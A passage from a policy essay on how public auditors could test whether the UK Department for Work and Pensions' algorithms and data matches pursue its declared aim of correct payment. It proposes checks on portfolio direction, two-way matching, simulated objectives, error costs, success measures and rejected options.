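Critics outside government can compare a ministry's promise with its query only if the ministry publishes the query, and most don't. Public auditors can demand it. The National Audit Act 1983 bars Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) from questioning the merits of a department's policy objectives, so the NAO couldn't report that DWP should give more priority to people it underpays, but it could report that DWP has a duty to pay people in full and rewards its staff for something else.

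Six checks would help an auditor make that comparison. All of them take the declared objective as given.

| Check | Question | Records needed | What would count as evidence of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | Whose debts and errors do the agency's systems look for? | Every system, with its cost, staff and caseload | Effort far out of line with the size of each loss, which differences in results can't explain |
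| Same data, both ways | What happens when a match suggests that the state owes the person money? | All mismatches, including those nobody opened | Staff open small likely overpayments and leave larger likely underpayments |
| Simulated objectives | Whom would the software pick if it ranked cases by the declared objective? | A random sample of fully checked cases, and the real selection scores | Different people, and more error corrected for the same money |
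| Cost of mistakes | Who pays for a false positive, and does payment stop during an appeal? | Suspensions, appeals, arrears, and claims closed without a reply | The agency leaves claimants' losses out when it works out whether a system succeeds |
| Success measures | Which corrections does the agency get credit for? | Targets, budget bids and supplier contracts | Credit in one direction only |
| Rejected options | Did anyone consider another direction, and why did they drop it? | Lists of options, minutes and cost estimates | Officials dropped a feasible option for a reason they knew was wrong |

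### What existing frameworks cover

Parts of several existing guides to auditing AI come close to these checks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* (2021) tells auditors to find out whether a system's goals represent "a balanced set of priorities", what problem the system should solve and what justifies its performance measures. It also tells them to ask which populations the system does not affect. That question could lead a determined auditor to someone like B, whom the benefit office underpays. But the framework's questions cover one system at a time, and GAO suggests comparing that system with conventional ways of pursuing the same goals.

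The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote joint guidance on machine learning in 2020. In a summary, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, the Norwegian office's chief data scientist, Beckstrom, recommends first asking, "Is there a clear goal on the desired achievement?" NAO's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* warns that developers often concentrate on one numerical measure and neglect other requirements, and that the officials who will use a model may not tell the developers what they need.

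The Office of the Auditor General of Norway's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* turns the joint guidance and an earlier Dutch framework into questions for auditors. They check whether an algorithm has a clearly defined purpose, which tasks it supports, whether anyone recorded the reasons for design choices and whether the developers compared it with alternative models. They score each answer 0 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high) and turn the total for each ethical principle into a percentage. A fair, secure and well-documented model for finding overpayments could score 100 per cent on every principle, even if the agency had never looked for anyone it underpaid.

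The Netherlands Court of Audit applied the Dutch framework in *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022) and found that only three of the nine met all its basic requirements. The other six had problems including weak control over performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. These problems all concern how well an agency runs a system it already has.

Neither GAO's governance and performance questions nor the Norwegian list covers why an agency chose one task over another that the same data would support. GAO comes closest when it advises managers to first consider whether a use of AI is "appropriate", but an agency can decide that A's query is appropriate without ever considering B's.

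A more recent audit does look beyond single systems. Twelve audit offices used more than 92 questions to compare their governments' readiness for AI, and EUROSAI (2026), the European association of such offices, published the results. It recommends that governments keep a consistent overview of all their AI projects and judge them on more than efficiency. If that overview also recorded whose losses each project is meant to detect, it would give an auditor most of the information needed for the portfolio check.

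### Counting systems by direction

A few counts of government AI by purpose already exist. The US Department of Justice listed 315 uses of AI for 2025, of which 188 were active, and about 62 per cent of its deployed uses were for law enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. That share is weak evidence of the department's choices, because law enforcement is its job and the category could include tools for catching employers as well as citizens. Dedyaev reports an earlier study of thirty American systems, which found mostly systems of control at the federal level and systems of support at the municipal level. The study has the same limitation, since a system that controls employers may support their workers.

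The federal government's full inventory is much larger, but published counts differ. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, 105 per cent more than a year earlier. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the increase at 69 per cent and mentions 41 agencies. The two must use different totals for 2024. Brookings also notes that agencies report their own uses, that some offices are unsure what to include, and that some entries have no identifier for tracking them from year to year.

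An auditor therefore needs a coding rule, written down before the counting starts. A simple one can be tried on DWP's *Business Critical Models in the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a public list of 137 models. The rule uses only each model's published name and description:

- Code it as looking for the state's losses if the text mentions fraud, overpayments, debt, eligibility verification or case reviews.
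- Code it as looking for claimants' losses if the text mentions underpayments or take-up.
- Code it as both if the model covers accuracy in either direction, and otherwise as neither.

| Direction | Models |
|---|---|
| State's losses | 15 |
| Claimants' losses | 2 |
| Both | 1 |
| Neither | 119 |

The two models for claimants' losses cover take-up of Pension Credit and State Pension underpayments to people whose records lack protection for years spent raising children or caring. The rule is crude, since it wrongly counts a model for a whole directorate that runs services as well as fraud work, and omits one for the new powers of entry, search and seizure. Correcting both mistakes leaves the total at 15.

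The ratio of 15 to 2 is much more lopsided than the losses, since overpayments are about twice the money that existing claimants miss. But most of these models are for planning and finance, and those don't choose anyone's claim for review. They show which losses DWP has built tools to forecast and manage. One policy can also appear more than once, as the bank-data power does.

The UK's algorithm register is a better place to count tools that affect people directly. Central government departments must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that interacts directly with the public, unless an exemption applies. The register had 125 records by April 2026, including 12 from DWP, according to Trendall.

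Two of those records show where coding gets difficult. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes the fraud-risk model for advances, which is clearly used to find the state's losses. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a tool that flags messages suggesting a claimant may be at risk of harm, so that staff answer them sooner. This tool may well save lives, but it finds no debt or error, so the right code is "neither". An auditor who coded it as the opposite of the fraud model would count one tool on each side and conclude that DWP is balanced.

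Counting people instead of tools would be even more misleading, because by volume DWP would appear to use software mostly to protect people. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) puts the number of messages at two million a month, while Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the advances model profiled around one million people in a year.

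A register that covers only AI would also miss much of what institutions automate. In response to a question about AI in January 2026, Western (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) told Parliament that DWP makes some automated decisions but doesn't use AI to automate decisions about access to its services. Robodebt needed only simple division rather than AI, so an auditor has to ask for every rule and query that selects people or changes what they receive.

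The auditor can then compare effort with losses. DWP's annual funding for fraud and error is about 8p for each £1 of overpayments. At the same rate, the £4.9 billion of official underpayments and unfulfilled eligibility would receive roughly £370 million. An agency shouldn't be expected to spend exactly that, because some errors are much harder to find than others, and case reviews can correct both kinds for one cost. But if DWP spends only a tenth of that amount, the auditor should ask how much of each kind of loss an extra £1 million would recover.

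### Following a match in both directions

Comparing two files normally produces mismatches in both directions. The auditor should get the output before anyone filters it, split it by who would gain from a correction, and trace what staff did with each group. Britain's National Fraud Initiative would be a natural place to start, because it tells participating bodies in its notice to look for underpayments too.

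Suppose a match produces 1,000 likely overpayments and 1,000 likely underpayments, and staff open 500 of the overpayment cases and 50 of the underpayment cases. An agency could produce these figures even if it cared equally about both kinds of error. This could happen if staff had time for only 550 cases and took the largest first, and the overpayments tended to be somewhat larger.

The auditor therefore has to compare the least promising cases staff opened with the most promising ones they left unopened. This means checking a random sample of unopened mismatches on each side to see how many are real.

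```
expected error = chance that the mismatch is real x likely amount

a likely overpayment that staff opened     50% x £200   = £100
a likely underpayment that staff left      40% x £1,000 = £400
```

If the two cost the same to check, the agency is behaving as if a pound owed to a claimant is worth at most a quarter of a pound owed to the state. One such pair could be an oversight, but hundreds would be good evidence of a mismatch and much harder to explain away than the raw count of 500 to 50.

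The check can mislead if the law treats the two kinds of case differently. If a claimant can't get extra money until they report a change, staff can't simply raise the award, so the auditor should look for whether they wrote to or phoned the claimant instead. The records may also be better evidence of one kind of error than the other, as a single bank balance is. If so, few of the likely underpayments will turn out to be real when the auditor checks the unopened cases.

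### Rerunning the selection

Elzayn and colleagues tested the IRS's choice of objective by ranking the same taxpayers in different ways. An auditor could do the same for benefits, using a random sample of claims that staff have checked thoroughly. Suppose an agency has time to review two of these three claims:

| Claimant | What a full review would find |
|---|---|
| P | Overpaid by 300 |
| Q | Underpaid by 400 |
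| R | Overpaid by 200 |

```
rank by overpayment        review P and R    corrects 500 of error    saves 500
rank by size of any error  review Q and P    corrects 700 of error    costs 100
```

If the declared objective is correct payment, the second ranking does better for the same amount of work. A finance ministry would object to the last column. The auditor should publish both columns, because they show what following the declared objective would cost.

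Real software has to predict these amounts, and its predictions may be much worse for one kind of error. The auditor should therefore train two models on the same information, one for each objective, and test them on claims that neither model has seen. The auditor should also compare the results with the agency's real selection. If a model trained on overpayments picks much the same people as the agency does, this suggests that the agency's rules select for overpayments, even if nobody wrote that down.

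DWP already has suitable data in the random sample of claims behind its error statistics. At the latest sampling rate, five years would give about 65,000 claims, close to the number of audits in the IRS study. But DWP's sample covers several benefits with different rules, so a model for any one benefit would have far fewer cases to learn from.

Developers could answer the Norwegian auditors' similar-sounding question about alternative models by comparing two ways of predicting overpayments. Both methods could be very accurate without ever finding Q.

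Deciding what the declared objective is requires some judgement, so the auditor should run the simulation with and without unfulfilled eligibility and report both results.

### Pricing the mistakes

For this check, the auditor takes a random sample of flags that turned out to be wrong and adds up what the claimant and the agency lost because of each one. The claimant's losses include money withheld, days without payment and the time it took to prove the claim was right. The agency's losses are mostly staff time.

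The sample has to include people who never replied. Appeal statistics leave them out, so an auditor who looked only at appeals in Michigan would have missed most of the harm.

A business case is stronger evidence of a mismatch if it counts stopped payments as a gain but leaves out the losses of people who were entitled to them. Serious harm to claimants doesn't show a mismatch by itself, because suspending a payment can stop a real debt from growing, and the agency may have weighed that against the harm.

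The records may not show who the mistakes affect either. Trendall reports that age is the only legally protected characteristic DWP has been able to measure fully in its fairness analysis of the advances model. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". An auditor can't fix this with better access, because DWP never collected much of the data.

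### Testing the success measures

An auditor can test any success measure by applying it to two corrections of equal size. In the four-person file, A is overpaid by 100 and B is underpaid by 100.

```
                                correct A    correct B
savings from counter-fraud work    +100           0
saving in benefit spending         +100        -100
total error corrected              +100        +100
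```

Only the last measure fits a declared aim of correct payment.

DWP's list of models describes several measures of savings. Its Wider Controls Metric estimates the savings to the taxpayer from preventing and detecting overpayments, so correcting B adds nothing to that figure. Another model forecasts the savings from counter-fraud work, and DWP uses it to bid for funding. However, the model for Pension Credit take-up also feeds into business cases, so they don't rely on savings alone.

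The most interesting entry is a calculation of the return on checking the accuracy of Housing Benefit awards, "both including and excluding the impact of identified underpayments". The description doesn't make clear whether underpayments raise or lower the return. Either way, DWP already has a way to report one programme's results with and without underpayments, and could try the same for Targeted Case Review.

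Narrow measures are common, so an auditor can infer only so much from them. EUROSAI found that governments often judge AI projects mainly on efficiency, so a narrow measure may come from habit. A fraud team can also reasonably have a fraud target. The auditor should therefore look at the targets of the most junior manager responsible for both kinds of error. If that manager gets credit only for savings, the agency's declared and specified objectives differ, whatever the reason.

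### Looking for rejected options

*Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, discusses DWP's "selective automation" of some processes but not others, and points to processes that DWP could automate to benefit claimants. An outsider can identify these gaps but can't tell whether anyone at DWP considered filling them.

An auditor can ask for the options that officials compared before they chose a system, find out when they rejected each alternative, and test the reason they gave. If they cited a lack of data, the auditor can check whether the agency held the data at the time. If they cited cost, the auditor can check whether anyone estimated it.

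Officials may never have thought of the alternative, or they may have rejected it for a reason that was true, as HMRC seems to have done when it dropped the plan to collect exact hours. A hidden aim becomes a serious possibility only if they rejected a workable option for a reason they knew was false.

Missing paperwork proves very little, because a team can change its objective without debating the ethics, as Passi and Barocas found. Once agencies know that auditors will look for rejected options, they may add a paragraph about those options after making the decision. Dated drafts and emails are harder to revise afterward than a final business case.

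According to the Pension Credit take-up entry in DWP's list of models, DWP based its earlier assumptions on centralising the service together with Housing Benefit for pensioners. In the Autumn Budget 2025, it reversed them and replaced them with assumptions about a "joined-up service". The entry doesn't give the reason. An auditor could ask how many more pensioners each version would have reached, and whether that affected the decision.

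### Dedyaev's coding scheme

Auditors can take some of this from Dedyaev's codebook, which gives each of its six features a scale and a rule about what evidence justifies a rating. The last column of the table shows a trial application of the codebook to DWP's Targeted Case Review, using public information.

| Feature | Scale | Targeted Case Review |
|---|---|---|
| Declared and actual function | They align, partly diverge or are opposites | Can't be rated: DWP doesn't publish how many awards went up |
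| Appeals | 0 none or only formal; 1 claimant carries the burden; 2 penalties wait for the result; 3 the state also bears the cost of errors | At least 1 |
| Place in law | 0 internal practice; 1 regulation; 2 a statute makes the algorithm part of the entitlement | 0 |
| Human oversight | 0 none or nominal; 1 after the software decides; 2 a person decides with the software's help | 2 |
| Main success measure | Control, support or mixed | Control: money saved |
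| Cost of false positives | On the state, mixed or on the recipient | Mixed |

The rating for human oversight is more favourable than DWP's critics might expect. Under the codebook, coders look at how often people reject the software's suggestions. DWP's agents found nothing wrong in most of the claims they reviewed, so they are not just approving whatever the software selects.

The first feature comes close to testing for objective misalignment, because a coder compares what an agency promises in its documents with how its decisions turn out. The features on appeals and false positives cover most of the check on the harm mistakes cause. But the scheme rates one system at one moment, so an auditor using it can't see that an agency has ten systems for overpayments and none for underpayments. It also has no feature for rejected options.

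An audit office could make the ratings more reliable by giving the same documents to two people and publishing how often they disagree.

### What outsiders can find out about DWP

| Check | What public documents show | What an auditor would need from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | More models for overpayments and debt than for money claimants miss | Every live rule and search, with its cost |
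| Same data, both ways | Some parents miss an extra amount although DWP pays their child's disability benefit | How many, how much, and whether anyone looks for them |
| Simulated objectives | DWP has a random sample of checked claims | The claim records and the selection rules |
| Cost of mistakes | DWP can suspend payments when claimants miss a deadline | How many had correct claims, and how long they waited |
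| Success measures | Large savings targets, and no matching target for money restored to claimants | Managers' own targets, and what the Treasury asked for |
| Rejected options | A change of plan on Pension Credit | The options and the reasons for dropping them |

The check on success measures gives the clearest result, because DWP is supposed to pay people in full but judges its main search for errors mostly by the money it saves. An auditor who looked inside might find an explanation for this gap, but nothing that could remove it.

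The public evidence on the portfolio supports the same conclusion but is much weaker, because DWP's list leaves out most of the rules that select claims. The public documents on rejected options provide little evidence either way.

The most useful thing an auditor could do next is run one query. The parents who miss the disabled child element appear in two of DWP's own sets of records:

```
child receives Disability Living Allowance
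AND parent receives Universal Credit for that child
AND the award has no disabled child element
```

The results would need checking, since not every such parent will qualify. But the NAO could then report how many do and how much they are owed, which no outsider can do. It could also check again a year later. If DWP had paid the parents by then, the most likely explanation for the earlier failure to pay would be that nobody had been looking for them. If DWP knew the number, had the power to act and still did nothing, the case for a different operative objective would be much stronger.

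### Secrecy

Members of the public have struggled to get even a list of DWP's tools. In January 2025 someone asked which AI tools DWP planned to put on the national register. DWP refused because it intended to publish the records later, at a time it would choose. When it received the request, it had published none, almost a year after the register became compulsory for departments.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which rules on such disputes, ordered DWP to hand over the list. ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2025) notes that the request was only for names, and that some of the tools were already in use or close to going out to tender. Another requester was less successful because ICO accepted, in *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2026), that answering a request about DWP's algorithms would cost more than the legal limit.

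*Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, a study of information requests about automated welfare, found that people who accepted standard refusals from the Department for Work and Pensions got less information than those who complained to the regulator.

DWP withheld 17 fields from its register entry on the advances model, including how much data the tool uses and with whom DWP shares it. DWP says the details could help people commit fraud, which is a reasonable concern about thresholds and warning signs. But unlike with an information request, a person who thinks a department has withheld too much from the register has no formal way to challenge it.

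An auditor can avoid most of this problem by examining the rules in private and publishing only totals. It would not help a criminal to learn that a data match found 1,000 likely underpayments and that staff opened cases on 50 of them. But the auditor needs a legal right to the data. When New York's labour department refused to support its fraud figure, the state's Comptroller could only criticise it.

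### Token projects

If auditors start counting systems by direction, agencies will notice, and they could balance the count without shifting much money. Suppose an agency has ten systems for finding overpayments, which together cost £95 million a year, and adds ten small outreach projects at £500,000 each. Its portfolio is now balanced by number, but only 5 per cent of the money goes on finding people who are missing out.

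Weighting by cost would expose this, but agencies can spend a lot on outreach that reaches nobody. A better measure is how much money arrived in people's bank accounts, preferably compared with the amount received by a similar group that the agency didn't contact. The auditor should also classify each system by what happens to its results. A case review shouldn't count as a search for underpayments just because a press release mentions underpayments.

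Auditors could do harm by treating every small project as a token effort. DWP's small trial of Pension Credit letters produced better evidence than many larger schemes. A new search for underpayments ought to start small, so that staff can find its mistakes before they write to everyone. Auditors can therefore learn more about an agency from whether it funds the expansion of successful pilots than from the size of a pilot in its first year.
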